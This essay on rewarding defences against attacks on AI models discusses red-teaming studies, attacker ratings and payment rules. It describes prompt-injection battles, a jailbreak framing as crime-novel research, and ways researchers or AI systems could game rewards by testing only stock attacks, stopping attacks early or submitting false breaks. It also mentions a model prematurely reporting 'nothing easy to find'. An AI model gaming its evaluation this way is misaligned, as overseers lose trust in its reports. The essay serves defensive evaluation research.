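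In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found such a symmetry in HAWK, which had survived two years of expert review. The work took the model about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The model worked with one researcher, who was not an expert in this type of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

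| Version of HAWK | Estimated cost of finding the key, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026), the technical paper on the attack, gives the figures for the two larger versions. Straznickas and Weis also ran the attack on HAWK-256, a weakened version, and recovered a key in a few hours on a single server. The larger versions remain impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the original security, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and the designers withdrew it from the competition.

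The reviewers had nearly found the attack. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), HAWK's co-designer Léo Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks came very close, and van Gent says that only one modest step was missing. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. A post on a cryptography blog, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), says that the attack used known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

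There had also been signs that the review was incomplete. A participant in a public forum thread, *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), quoted NIST as saying that HAWK's relatively novel security assumptions still needed "a more complete understanding."

These details make the AI system's achievement look smaller but the warning for evaluators more serious. The reviewers were experts who knew the design, and two of them had described exactly what a successful attack would need. They shared the same literature and the same ideas about what was worth trying, so their failures were not 300 independent attempts. A reward for surviving their review would have gone to a scheme one modest step from a serious attack.

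An AI attacker can also give up too early. In the HAWK work, one of the model's agents rejected the key idea as infeasible before a second agent found a way to use it. Anthropic also asked Claude to improve on the best attacks against weakened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Claude at first reported that there was "nothing easy to find". A researcher told it to keep going and look for new ideas, and it then found an attack on a seven-round version of the ten-round cipher that Anthropic estimates is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. An evaluator who had accepted the first report would have recorded a failed attack and learned almost nothing about the cipher.

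## Measuring how strong an attack was

Paying only for defences that survive adequate attacks requires a way to distinguish a serious attempt that failed from one that ended too early, as Claude's first attempt on AES did.

Published red-teaming work is of limited help in measuring an attack's strength. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 studies that attacked AI agents and released code, prompts or data. The studies used different metrics and seldom tested defences adaptively, which makes their results hard to compare. To compare attackers on a common scale, an evaluator can record each attacker's resources, test it on defences with known weaknesses, or rate it by its results against many opponents.

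### Points for time, skill and access

Security laboratories have long scored attacks by what they take to carry out. The Common Criteria are the international standard for certifying security products, and their *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) includes a points table for "attack potential". Evaluators score an attack on five factors and add up the points.

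| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the weakness and carry out the attack | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to two weeks, 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
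| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

If the attacker could never get enough access, the attack counts as impossible in practice and gets no score. A total of 0 to 9 is Basic, 10 to 13 is Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 is Moderate, 20 to 24 is High, and 25 or more is Beyond High. The attacker's motivation gets no points of its own because it is hard to turn into a probability of attack.

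Imagine a filter that screens requests to a chatbot, and an attacker who gets past it.

| What the attack took | Level | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks of work | Up to a month | 4 |
| One specialist in attacking language models | Expert | 6 |
| A design document that partner companies see under a confidentiality agreement | Restricted | 3 |
| Ten days of access to the chatbot | Moderate | 4 |
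| Rented processors and a purpose-built attack program | Specialised | 4 |
| **Total** | **High** | **21** |

A filter certified against Moderate attackers would keep its certificate, since this attack takes more than a Moderate attacker has. This one attack would be enough to fail a filter claimed to resist High attackers. If the company then published the design document, the knowledge would be worth 0 points instead of 3. The total would drop to 18, which is Moderate, so the filter certified against Moderate attackers would fail too. If the specialist released the attack program, a layman might need only a day and easy access, for a total of 1 point.

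The numbers are conventions. Common Criteria describes them as "not mathematically proven" and allows evaluators to choose values in between. Even its own worked example is debatable, because a layman guesses a short numerical code in about 42 hours and the attack scores 1, although the table suggests that easy access should add a second point. Even so, the table has gained status. The annex that contains it is only informative in the 2022 text, but the standards organisations ISO and IEC publish the same methodology, and their *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) lists the annex on vulnerability assessment as normative, or binding.

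The generic table also needs changes or extra guidance before evaluators can apply it to deep learning, according to a proposal for a new ISO/IEC standard on image recognition. The proposal suggests restating the factors in terms that researchers already report, such as whether the attacker can see inside the model, how much processor time the attack needs and how many queries it makes. Such a table would also help evaluators decide which published attacks to try. By the proposal's count, about 2,750 papers from 2022 to 2024 had "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. The standard was still a working draft in March 2026, according to a liaison statement from its working group, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026).

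This approach is attractive for a reward because somebody can check the entries. Logs record query counts and processor time, and the evaluator knows which documents the red team received. *Claudini* proposes a minimum standard that is also of this kind, since it specifies the sort of search a defence must face.

The Common Criteria score attacks that work, so the points measure what the attack needed to succeed. For a failed attack, the same points measure only what the attacker used. An expert who receives the most closely guarded design documents and then does nothing useful for seven months would score 36 points, well into the Beyond High range: 6 for expertise, 11 for access to the documents and 19 for time. The evaluator can add those 11 points just by sending a file.

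Two attackers with identical entries can also differ greatly in skill. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) describe Security Arena, a benchmark in which one AI system has several rounds to make another break a rule of its task, for example by revealing a password. They also held a competition in which 22 attack programs ran on the same open model with the same limit of ten rounds. The programs differed in how they wrote prompts, kept track of the exchange and read the replies, and their success rates spanned 23 percentage points.

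### Defences with known weaknesses

An evaluator can learn more by giving the attacker a target it should be able to break. Airports test their screeners the same way, by sending a dummy weapon through the scanner.

A *reference defence* has a known weakness. The evaluator mixes several of them, unlabelled, with the defences under test, and gives the attacker the same information, time and computing power for each defence. The share of these weaknesses that the attacker finds is an estimate of its chance of finding a similar one in another defence.

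Suppose that half of all new defences have a weakness of this kind. Out of 100 defences, an attacker that finds four weaknesses in ten will break 20 and fail on 80. Of those 80, 30 are weak, so a defence that survives still has a 37.5% chance of being weak. An attacker that finds nine in ten will break 45 and fail on 55, of which only five are weak. A defence that survives this attacker has a 9% chance of being weak. In general, if *s* is the share of weaknesses the attacker finds,

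chance that a surviving defence is weak = (1 − *s*) / (2 − *s*)

Ten reference defences give only a rough estimate of *s*. If nine of the ten are found, the 95% range for *s* is about 60% to 98%, and at the lower end a surviving defence would have a 29% chance of being weak. If 90 of 100 are found, the range narrows to between 83% and 94%.

Adding more reference defences does not help if they have the wrong kind of weaknesses. For example, the simplified exercises in *AutoAdvExBench* would have been a poor reference set for real research code.

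Security Arena offers some evidence on how often attacks that beat one model also beat others. It resent 62 series of attack messages that had already worked, unchanged, three times to each of three defending models. The attacks worked in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12% against the other two. Series that had beaten GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while series that had beaten Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A live attacker can adapt, so it should do better against a new target than these resent messages did. Still, evaluators could reach very different conclusions about what an attacker can do against other models, depending on whether they used GPT-5.4 or Gemini as the reference.

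The 67% success rate also means that an attack known to work failed a third of the time against the same model. An evaluator who allows only one attempt per reference defence will therefore mark down some attackers that had found the weakness.

The reference defences must also be neither too easy nor too hard to break, because a weakness found by every attacker or by no attacker cannot separate strong attackers from weak ones. Jain and colleagues screened their tasks by pairing stronger attackers with weaker defenders and the reverse. When the same model played both sides, they aimed for a success rate between 30% and 70%. But difficulty is hard to keep constant across models. In one task, the attacker tries to make an AI system order an absurd quantity of stock. The attacker succeeded in 44 of 50 battles when a small open model played both sides, and in none of 45 when Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4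 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked and defended. Those three models produced no successful attacks in six of the 21 tasks.

Defences with published weaknesses make poor references too, since the attacker may have read the solution during training. An attacker that recognises the reference defences could do its best on them and hold back on everything else, so the evaluator has to keep making new references that look like ordinary submissions.

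### A rating for each side

Chess players get a rating from their results, and a win against a strong opponent counts for more than a win against a beginner. The Bradley–Terry model applies the same idea to attackers and defences. It uses *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

ln(share of attacks stopped / share that succeed) = defence's rating − attacker's rating

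The evaluator runs many pairings of attackers and defences, then finds the ratings that best fit all the results. Only differences between ratings matter, so the evaluator fixes the scale by giving one attacker a rating of 0.

| Defence | Attacker's rating | Attacks stopped | Log-odds | Defence's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 90% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| D | 2.2 | 50% | 0 | 2.2 |

C and D have equal ratings because D faced a much stronger attacker, whereas a reward equal to the share of attacks stopped would put C far ahead. The model also predicts that C should stop about 50% of attacks from the stronger attacker, which the evaluator can test. If C stops only 10%, a single rating does not describe C.

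A defence that stops every attack can't be given a rating. The share of attacks that succeed is zero, so the formula divides by zero, and however high a rating the evaluator tries, a higher one fits the results slightly better. If a defence stops nothing, a lower rating always fits slightly better. Attackers that always or never win can't be rated either, for the same reason.

The evaluator can still set a lower limit on the defence's rating. After 300 failed attempts, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 1%, so the defence's rating is at least ln(99/1), or 4.6, above the attacker's. If the attacker is weak, with a rating of −3, the lower limit is only 1.6, and ten times as many attempts would raise it by just 2.3. A better attacker needs far fewer attempts. Thirty attempts by an attacker that succeeds about half the time are enough to estimate the defence's rating to within about 0.7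 either way.

Some statisticians get around the problem by adding half a success to the results. This produces a rating, but one that depends on the number of attempts. A perfect record over 30 attempts gives a rating 4.1 above the attacker's, and one over 300 gives 6.4, even if the defence is the same.

A rating also applies to a model together with its prompts and tools. In 2026, researchers rated six models as attackers and as monitors. Attackers seemed to improve faster than monitors as models became more capable, but the trend reversed once the researchers properly elicited both sides' abilities. The error bars were wide enough to leave both trends in doubt.

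### Equal ratings, opposite weaknesses

Rating each side with a single number assumes that a stronger attacker is stronger against every defender. Security Arena has a clear counterexample. In one task, the defender is a coding assistant that can see a previous user's password and must not reveal it. In another, the defender decides which papers a conference accepts, and the attacker writes an author's rebuttal that may contain forged reviewer scores. Jain and colleagues ran 60 battles per defender on each task, 20 with each of three attacking models.

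| Defender | Password revealed | Paper wrongly accepted | Both tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 30 of 120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 60 | 26 of 60 | 29 of 120 |

The two defenders would get almost the same rating on the combined results, even though Opus is the easier target for an attacker who wants the password and Gemini for one who wants to publish a bad paper. Opus had a perfect record on the papers, but the true success rate of attacks on it could still be up to 6%.

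An average can hide the effect of a defence in the same way. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defenders' instructions, telling them to trust the main part of a document over later additions that contradict it. Across six tasks, successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270, a rating gain of about 0.7. Wrongly accepted papers fell from 13 of 45 to none, but revealed passwords stayed at 18 of 45.

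The evaluator can give each defence a separate rating for every kind of attack. This requires more battles and runs into the problem of perfect scores much sooner. It also covers only the kinds of attack that someone thought to list.

### Which attacker, and for how long

The main Security Arena experiment shows how much the choice of attacker matters. Each of three models attacked itself and the other two on 21 tasks. Each battle lasted up to 15 rounds. The attacker could see its earlier attempts, the replies and the grader's feedback, while the defender started every round afresh. Each percentage below comes from 105 battles.

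| Attacker | Success against Opus 4.6 | Success against GPT-5.4 | Success against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 14.3% | 15.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.9% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini look equally safe when GPT-5.4 is the only attacker, but Gemini fails more than three times as often as GPT-5.4 when Gemini is the attacker.

The forged reviewer scores are a starker case. In the larger follow-up, GPT-5.4 did not fool Gemini in any of its 20 battles, while Opus succeeded in 11 of 20 and Gemini itself in 15 of 20. An evaluator with only GPT-5.4's results would have put the 95% upper limit on the success rate at 16%, which is correct for GPT-5.4 but very misleading as a measure of the defence.

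The obvious remedy is to use several attackers. Jain and colleagues report that three together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, but the three also ran three times as many battles. Two inputs counted as distinct unless they matched exactly, which long messages rarely do, and for every defender the combined total equals the sum of the three separate totals. The count therefore cannot show whether the attackers found different weaknesses or different wordings for the same ones. The conference papers are better evidence for using several attackers, because one attacker missed a weakness there that two others found easily.

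The number of rounds matters at least as much. The next table shows the successes up to a given round in the same battles.

| Rounds counted | Success against Opus 4.6 | Success against GPT-5.4 | Success against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

In a one-round test, all three models would have looked nearly perfect. Opus looks slightly weaker than GPT-5.4 after three rounds and slightly stronger after 15, though chance could explain both gaps. Attack success was still rising when the battles ended, so, as with the effort curves in the misuse safety case, we can infer little from the last point about how a more patient attacker would do.

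Extra rounds help mainly because the attacker learns from them. In a separate test on three tasks, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles. Attackers without that history also had 15 attempts but won none of 36. If strength were measured only by the number of queries, the two groups would have looked equally strong.

More accurate information did not always produce a better attack. Jain and colleagues also tested defenders that remembered the whole conversation. Attackers whose instructions wrongly described the defender as forgetful won 17 of 54 battles, and those with correct instructions won 8 of 54. The difference may be partly luck, but it is a reason to check what the attacker did with information before awarding points for it.

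All these figures depend on what counts as a success. The main results mostly use specific checks, such as whether a certain field in the reply contains a forbidden value. When Jain and colleagues searched the whole reply for protected text, including in quotations and refusals, the total rose from 108 successes to 152 out of 945. Successes against Opus nearly doubled, from 25 to 48 out of 315, while those against GPT-5.4 rose only from 30 to 34. The wider search isn't clearly a better measure, because it also counts replies that merely repeat what the attacker wrote. But using it makes Opus look less secure than GPT-5.4 instead of more secure, and would change any ratings based on these battles.

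## Writing a minimum attack strength into the reward

A defence's score depends on the attacker, the number of rounds and the definition of success, so a reward based on that score must specify all three. Payment rules can do this in several ways, and their effects are easiest to compare on a single example.

### Two researchers

Two AI systems do safety research, and each can earn up to 100 points for a defence. The honest one has built a decent defence and attacks it as hard as a competent outsider would. The careless one has built a poor defence that happens to stop the best-known attacks, which are the only ones it tries. The success rates below are invented.

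| Attacker | Fair defence | Poor defence |
|---|---|---|
| Stock attacks from public collections | 10% | 4% |
| Competent attacker with the design and 100 hours | 40% | 90% |
| Best attack that anybody finds within a year | 50% | 95% |

### Researchers who attack their own work

The cheapest rule lets each researcher supply the attacks:

pay = 100 × (1 − success rate of the researcher's own attacks)

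The honest researcher receives a reward of 60 and the careless one receives 96. The honest researcher could raise its reward to 90 without changing the defence, by discarding its own attack and running the stock attacks.

A fixed attack can be easy to stop. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest for image classifiers with a warm-up round against three fixed attacks, and they wrote a defence that completely stops two of them in a few lines of code. It adds a little random noise to each image and reports the classifier's answer without any probabilities. The noise stops an attack that moves along the boundary between two answers, because it keeps shifting that boundary. The other attack fails because it needs the probabilities to estimate a gradient. Brown and colleagues gave this as an example of an uninteresting defence, since it does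 nothing about the underlying problem.

Like a control red team, a researcher testing its own defence knows the design perfectly and can prepare for as long as it likes, but it doesn't want the attack to succeed. Chen and colleagues avoided part of the problem by choosing the benchmarks themselves.

### Paying somebody else to break it

A separate attacker has a reason to succeed if it earns whatever the researcher loses:

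researcher's pay = 100 × (1 − success rate)

attacker's pay = 100 × success rate

With the competent attacker, the honest researcher earns 60 and the careless one 10. But paying attackers motivates them without making them more skilled. If the attacker can do no better than the stock attacks, the honest researcher earns 90 and the careless one 96, so the careless one is ahead again.

A bounty also limits how hard anyone will try. If a break pays $500 and the attacker sees a one-in-ten chance of success, the attempt is worth at most $50 of work. Defences that look strong therefore attract less effort, even when they are weak. Paying the attacker for its time as well as its successes reduces this problem.

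*Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019) describes contests for people that worked on this principle. Some teams wrote small programs with security requirements, and others read the source code and looked for flaws. Each distinct flaw cost the builders points and earned points for the breakers. Breakers who found the same flaw split the points, which made hard-to-find flaws more valuable. Builders and breakers had no reason to help each other, because one side's gain was the other's loss. Parker and colleagues caution that some programs may get less scrutiny than others, and that breakers may look for easy flaws anyway.

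Opposed payments do not prevent collusion if a team cares about only one of the two scores. In *House Rules* (2018), Price, Zhivich and colleagues explain how they designed the scoring for the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for programs that find and repair software flaws without human help. They worried that an entrant in the qualifying round might register many "sock puppet" teams, which would submit only attacks it already knew how to stop. The entrant's defence would then have an excellent record against many apparent rivals.

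An attacker can also claim breaks that are not real. In one of the contests that Parker and colleagues ran, 68 teams submitted 24,796 test cases, and an automatic check against a correct program rejected 15,314 (62%) of them.

Checking is harder when the judge is a language model. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, trained attackers against the safeguards of a financial-services chatbot. One task was to slip a particular piece of personal data past a detector. An attacker could seem to win by leaving the data out or changing a digit, though the detector had then missed nothing. In other cases the judge credited the attacker even though the reply had not broken the intended policy. Liu and colleagues now credit an attacker with evading the detector only if the attack contains the exact data. They also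 drop attempts in which the system or the judge failed to respond properly, so that a crash does not count as a successful attack.

False breaks do more harm to the better researcher. If the judge wrongly credits one failed attack in five, the measured success rate rises by 12 points on the fair defence, from 40% to 52%, but by only 2 points on the poor one, from 90% to 92%.

An attacker that submits many doubtful breaks should pay for the bad ones. AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the rulebook for the final of a contest between AI systems that find and patch software flaws, has a formula for this. Each challenge score is multiplied by

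1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

where *r* is the share of submissions that are accurate. A system that is right half the time keeps 94% of its points, and one that is right a tenth of the time keeps 34%. The formula forgives occasional mistakes but makes mass guessing unprofitable.

### How current training rewards attackers and defenders

Developers already train models with opposed rewards, as Wallace and colleagues did with GPT-Red. But the reward goes to the model under attack, not to a researcher who designed a defence for it.

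*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, October 2026) is a clear example. The attacker writes a complete job for an AI agent, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results the tools will return, and inserts something harmful into it. The defender attempts the job eight times. A judging model decides whether each attempt was safe and whether it completed the legitimate part of the job.

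defender's reward = safety (+1 or −1) + usefulness (+1 or −1)

attacker's reward = −(average of the defender's eight rewards)

If six of eight attempts are safe and complete, one is safe but unfinished, and one is unsafe and unfinished, the defender averages 1.25 and the attacker gets −1.25. Refusing a job that has a legitimate part earns the defender 0 instead of 2.

However, the formula gives 0 both to a safe attempt that leaves the job unfinished and to an unsafe attempt that finishes it. An attacker can therefore gain as much by setting a job that is simply too difficult as by setting one that leads the defender to misbehave.

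Wang and colleagues started both the attacker and the defender from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and first trained the attacker on some worked examples. They compared the resulting defender with one trained against an attacker that had stopped learning. Lower figures are better.

| Test | Original model | Attacker fixed after practice | Attacker keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench, attack success | 49.1% | 31.0% | 17.8% |
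| MCP Security Bench, attack success | 60.4% | 38.6% | 31.3% |
| AgentDojo, attack success | 22.2% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| AgentHarm, harm score | 50.4 | 30.0 | 6.5 |

The last column also reflects a second change, which gives more weight to jobs on which the defender's results vary. Without this change, attack success on Agent-SafetyBench was 22.9%, so the learning attacker accounts for about 8 of the 13 points gained over the fixed attacker. The defender also improved on two of three tests of general ability and stayed about level on the third.

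The attacker also improved. In a separate test on jobs held out from training, the final attacker beat the original defender 92.6% of the time and the final defender 49.8% of the time. Against models it had never trained with, its success rate rose from 43.7% to 80.7% on Llama 3.3 70B and from 12.3% to 22.5% on GPT-5. The final defender looks fairly safe on Agent-SafetyBench, at 17.8%, but loses about half the time to the attacker it trained with. The two tests use different jobs, so attacker strength may not explain all of the difference.

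Researchers at Microsoft put more effort into scoring the attack itself. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, had GPT-4.1 mark each ingredient of an attack from 0 to 10 and combined the marks into two scores, one for the reply and one for the attacker's prompt:

attack score = alignment × (harm + detail) / 200

prompt score = faithfulness × (strategy + coherence) / 200

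Alignment measures how well the reply serves the harmful goal, and faithfulness measures how closely the prompt sticks to that goal. Because they multiply the other marks, an attacker that achieves something else gets almost no reward. A reply with 9 for harm, 9 for detail and 1 for alignment scores 0.09, whereas a plain average of the three marks would give it 0.63. The attack score can still reward a harmless reply, since one with full marks for alignment and detail but none for harm scores 0.5.

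The attacker's reward gives the prompt score half the weight of the attack score. The defender earns 1 minus the attack score on harmful requests and a separate helpfulness score on harmless ones. Its reward drops to zero if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request are non-Latin, because otherwise it could confuse the judge by switching languages.

The best attacker, a 14-billion-parameter model, succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 90% of the requests in one test and 91% in another, up from 59% and 60% before training. Models that had lost their safety training but had not practised attacking never succeeded on more than 55%. Bullwinkel and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter defender against attackers of two sizes.

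| Test | Original defender | Trained with 7B attacker | Trained with 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, attack success | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak, attack success | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| DAN, attack success | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| WildGuardTest, attack success | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered | 99.2% | 95.6% | 88.8% |

The larger attacker produced a safer defender, but that defender also refused more harmless requests. Each defender was trained only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

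It also helps if the attacker practices before facing the defender. Without practice, the attacker fell behind early, because stopping weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Over three runs, WildJailbreak attacks then succeeded against the defender 32.1% of the time on average, compared with 21.8% for the full method, though the runs varied widely. *MAGIC* (2026) addresses this problem by first training its attacker on a pool of example attacks.

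Even a trained attacker can become predictable. The attacker that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained ended up presenting nearly every request as research for a thriller or crime novel, because its reward encouraged any framing that worked and did not reward variety. They suspect that this is why the defender still did poorly on DAN, a collection of older jailbreaks in a different style. The defender in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), whose reward need not be the exact opposite of the attacker's, let through only 10.3% of the DAN attacks. But it answered only 81.2% of the harmless requests in another test, compared with 93.6% to 95.6% for the Microsoft defenders.

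These methods are all meant to strengthen the attacker, but none adjusts the defender's reward if the attacker is still weak, so the defender gets the same reward for stopping a weak attack as a strong one.

### An attacker that has to qualify

A reward can include an explicit minimum by requiring the attacker to prove itself on reference defences:

pay = 100 × (1 − success rate) if the attacker breaks at least 8 of 10 reference defences, and 0 otherwise

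Suppose the researchers again supply their own attackers. The honest researcher earns 60 because its attacker breaks nine of the ten, which makes its result count. The careless researcher earns nothing because its stock attacks break only two.

Ten reference defences are too few if a researcher can keep trying. An attacker that finds only half of all such weaknesses will pass 5.5% of the time, so a researcher that enters 20 such attackers has a 68% chance of getting at least one through. With 20 defences and a pass mark of 16, each attacker's chance of passing falls to 0.6%, and the chance that at least one of the 20 attackers passes falls to 11%. An attacker that finds 90% of the weaknesses still passes 96% of the time.

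A dishonest researcher could instead qualify with a good attacker and then stop it early when it attacks the researcher's own defence, which would bring the researcher's reward back to 96. The evaluator therefore has to run the attacker and keep the reference defences unlabelled.

The Cyber Grand Challenge tried scoring with and without such a minimum, using known attacks instead of known defences. In the qualifying round, a repaired program had to stop at least one attack written by the original flaw's author, or its security score was zero. A team that returned the faulty program unchanged therefore got nothing. In the final, Price and colleagues scored security only by rival teams' attacks, because the known attacks would probably not work on programs that kept changing. A team that did nothing then earned 2 points in any round in which no rival broke its program, the same as a team that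 had repaired its program perfectly but attacked nobody.

### A frozen defence and an unfamiliar attacker

Under another rule, the researcher submits a finished defence and cannot change it. The evaluator then chooses an attacker that the researcher has never met and gives it the code, the description and time to prepare:

pay = 100 × (1 − success rate of the new attacker)

If the new attacker is competent, the honest researcher earns 60 and the careless one earns 10. The attacker moves second and has most of the advantages a control red team has.

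In the Cyber Grand Challenge final, rivals could download each repaired program and study it before it went into service. A team that repaired a program lost a round's points for it, a penalty meant to reflect real-life downtime.

*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) gives an example of how changing the attacker can reveal weaknesses in safeguards. It describes a system that automatically develops safeguards for AI agents by learning from failures under fixed attacks. Overall, the approach also held up against two kinds of adaptive attack. One version did less well against both, possibly because its rules about the agent's actions missed attacks that were reworded or that spread the harm over several steps.

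An attacker does not stay unfamiliar for long, because the researcher learns a little from each score about what the attacker misses. An AI system that makes hundreds of submissions can learn a lot this way. So the evaluator has to keep replacing the attacker, or withhold all scores until a batch is finished. Automated search could supply the replacements. *Claudini* suggests turning some safety benchmarks into research environments, so that agents competing on them would produce new attacks as a by-product.

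A new attacker may also be weak. If it is no better than the stock attacks, the careless researcher wins 96 to 90, so requiring an unfamiliar attacker is not enough unless its skill is also tested.

### Paying for the attacker's effort

Nearly every defence fails eventually, but some take much more work to break. A rule can pay for the difference:

pay = hours a competent attacker needs to break the defence, up to 100

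Suppose a defence counts as broken once a quarter of attempts succeed. If breaking the fair defence takes 20 hours and breaking the poor one takes one hour, the researchers earn 20 and 1. The stock attacks never reach a quarter on either defence, so if only those were used, both researchers would earn 100.

The easy way to cheat is to waste the attacker's time. If the careless researcher makes its defence respond ten times more slowly, the attacker may need ten hours instead of one, and the reward rises from 1 to 10 even though the defence is no more secure. Counting the attacker's queries and computing power instead of hours removes most of that benefit. Brown and colleagues planned for this by requiring readable code and a minimum speed of one image per minute on a standard processor in their contest rules. They also considered smaller prizes for defences that survived for only part of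 the contest period, but calendar days are a poor measure of effort if nobody is attacking.

### Holding back part of the pay

The last rule lets the researchers test their own work again, but gives them only half of the claimed score immediately. They receive the other half after a year, unless somebody finds an attack with a success rate more than 15 percentage points above the reported one.

The honest researcher reported 40%. The best attack of the year reaches 50%, which is within the margin, so the researcher earns the full 60 points. The careless researcher reported 4%, but the best attack reaches 95%, which is outside the margin, so the researcher keeps only 48 of 96 points.

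This depends on somebody taking the trouble to attack. If *p* is the chance that anyone exposes the poor defence within the year,

careless researcher's average pay = 96 × (1 − *p*/2)

The careless researcher comes out ahead unless *p* is more than 75%. Withholding all the pay lowers that threshold to 37.5%. A researcher could also reduce *p* by working on something so obscure that nobody attacks it.

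Brown and colleagues proposed a version in which a team could put up the prize money for breaking its own defence and get it back if the defence survived. A deposit may suit a company or a human researcher, but reinforcement learning needs rewards much sooner than a year after the work, and by then the developer may have replaced the model that did it.

### How close existing schemes come

The table shows what each rule pays and what it secures for the attacker. Figures in brackets apply to an attacker no better than the stock attacks or, in the last row, to a year in which nobody attacks.

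| Rule | Honest researcher | Careless researcher | What the attacker is sure to have | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own attacks | 60 | 96 | Knowledge and time, but no motive | Common in published research |
| Paid attacker | 60 (90) | 10 (96) | A motive | Model training and contests |
| Qualified attacker | 60 | 0 | Skill | Related test in one contest |
| Frozen defence, new attacker | 60 (90) | 10 (96) | Knowledge and time | Partly, in contests |
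| Pay by effort | 20 (100) | 1 (100) | Time | Rough version proposed in 2018 |
| Held-back pay | 60 (60) | 48 (96) | Time | Related deposit proposed in 2018 |

Of these rules, only rewarding the attacker is an established way to train models. The last four are hypothetical as rewards for AI researchers, and no published scheme appears to require the full set of control-style advantages for such a reward.

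The contest that Brown and colleagues proposed comes closest. Entrants would submit a classifier that tells birds from bicycles and may decline to answer when it is unsure. It would have to answer correctly on 80% of a private set of ordinary images, so it couldn't win by always declining. Attackers would get the source code, the training code and the finished model, and could use any image that human judges unanimously agreed was plainly a bird or a bicycle. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money.

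That would give the attackers knowledge, time and a motive, but nobody would test their skill. A defence could win because the best attackers were busy with something else. The contest is harsher than a control evaluation in one respect, because a single confident mistake breaks a defence. According to a copy of the project's page on Ecosyste.ms, in April 2020 the organisers were still checking a claimed solution to the warm-up and preparing to launch the full contest.

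### The best combination and its cost

The paid attacker, the qualifying test and the frozen defence make up for one another's weaknesses. The researcher submits a defence and can't change it afterwards. The evaluator picks an attacker who is unfamiliar with the defence, provides its design and a fixed budget, and mixes some unlabelled reference defences in with the submissions. The attacker earns a reward for each break that a separate check confirms. If the attacker misses too many reference defences, the evaluator discards the results and brings in another attacker. The researcher should not lose pay when this happens, because the evaluator chose the attacker.

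Under this combination, the honest researcher earns 60 and the careless one earns 10. A weak attacker is unlikely to qualify and so reverse that order. When nearly every submission breaks, pay could be based on effort instead of the success rate. Holding back pay is too slow for training, but it could help an organisation that buys defences from others.

The price depends on how many submissions share the fixed costs:

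cost per submission = *a* × *c* × (1 + *R*/*B*) + *F*/*B* + *v*

Here *a* is the number of attackers, *c* the cost of one attack, *R* the number of reference defences, *B* the number of submissions in the batch, *F* the cost of preparing new attackers and references, and *v* the cost of checking the claimed breaks.

The agents in *AutoAdvExBench* cost up to $3.74 per defence, so I use $4 for *c*. With three attackers, 20 references, 100 submissions, and guesses of $5,000 for preparation and $5 per submission for checking, the total is about $69 per submission. Most of that is preparation, so a batch of 1,000 would cost only about $22 per submission. But submitters would wait longer for scores from a larger batch, or have more chances to learn about the attacker if the evaluator released scores early.

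The $4 is probably much too low, because those agents failed on most of the real defences they attacked. If an attacker good enough to qualify costs $400 per defence, a batch of 100 would cost about $1,500 per submission in total. Grading all 1,601 methods from the study by Chen and colleagues would then cost about $2.4 million, compared with $111,000 at the lower price.

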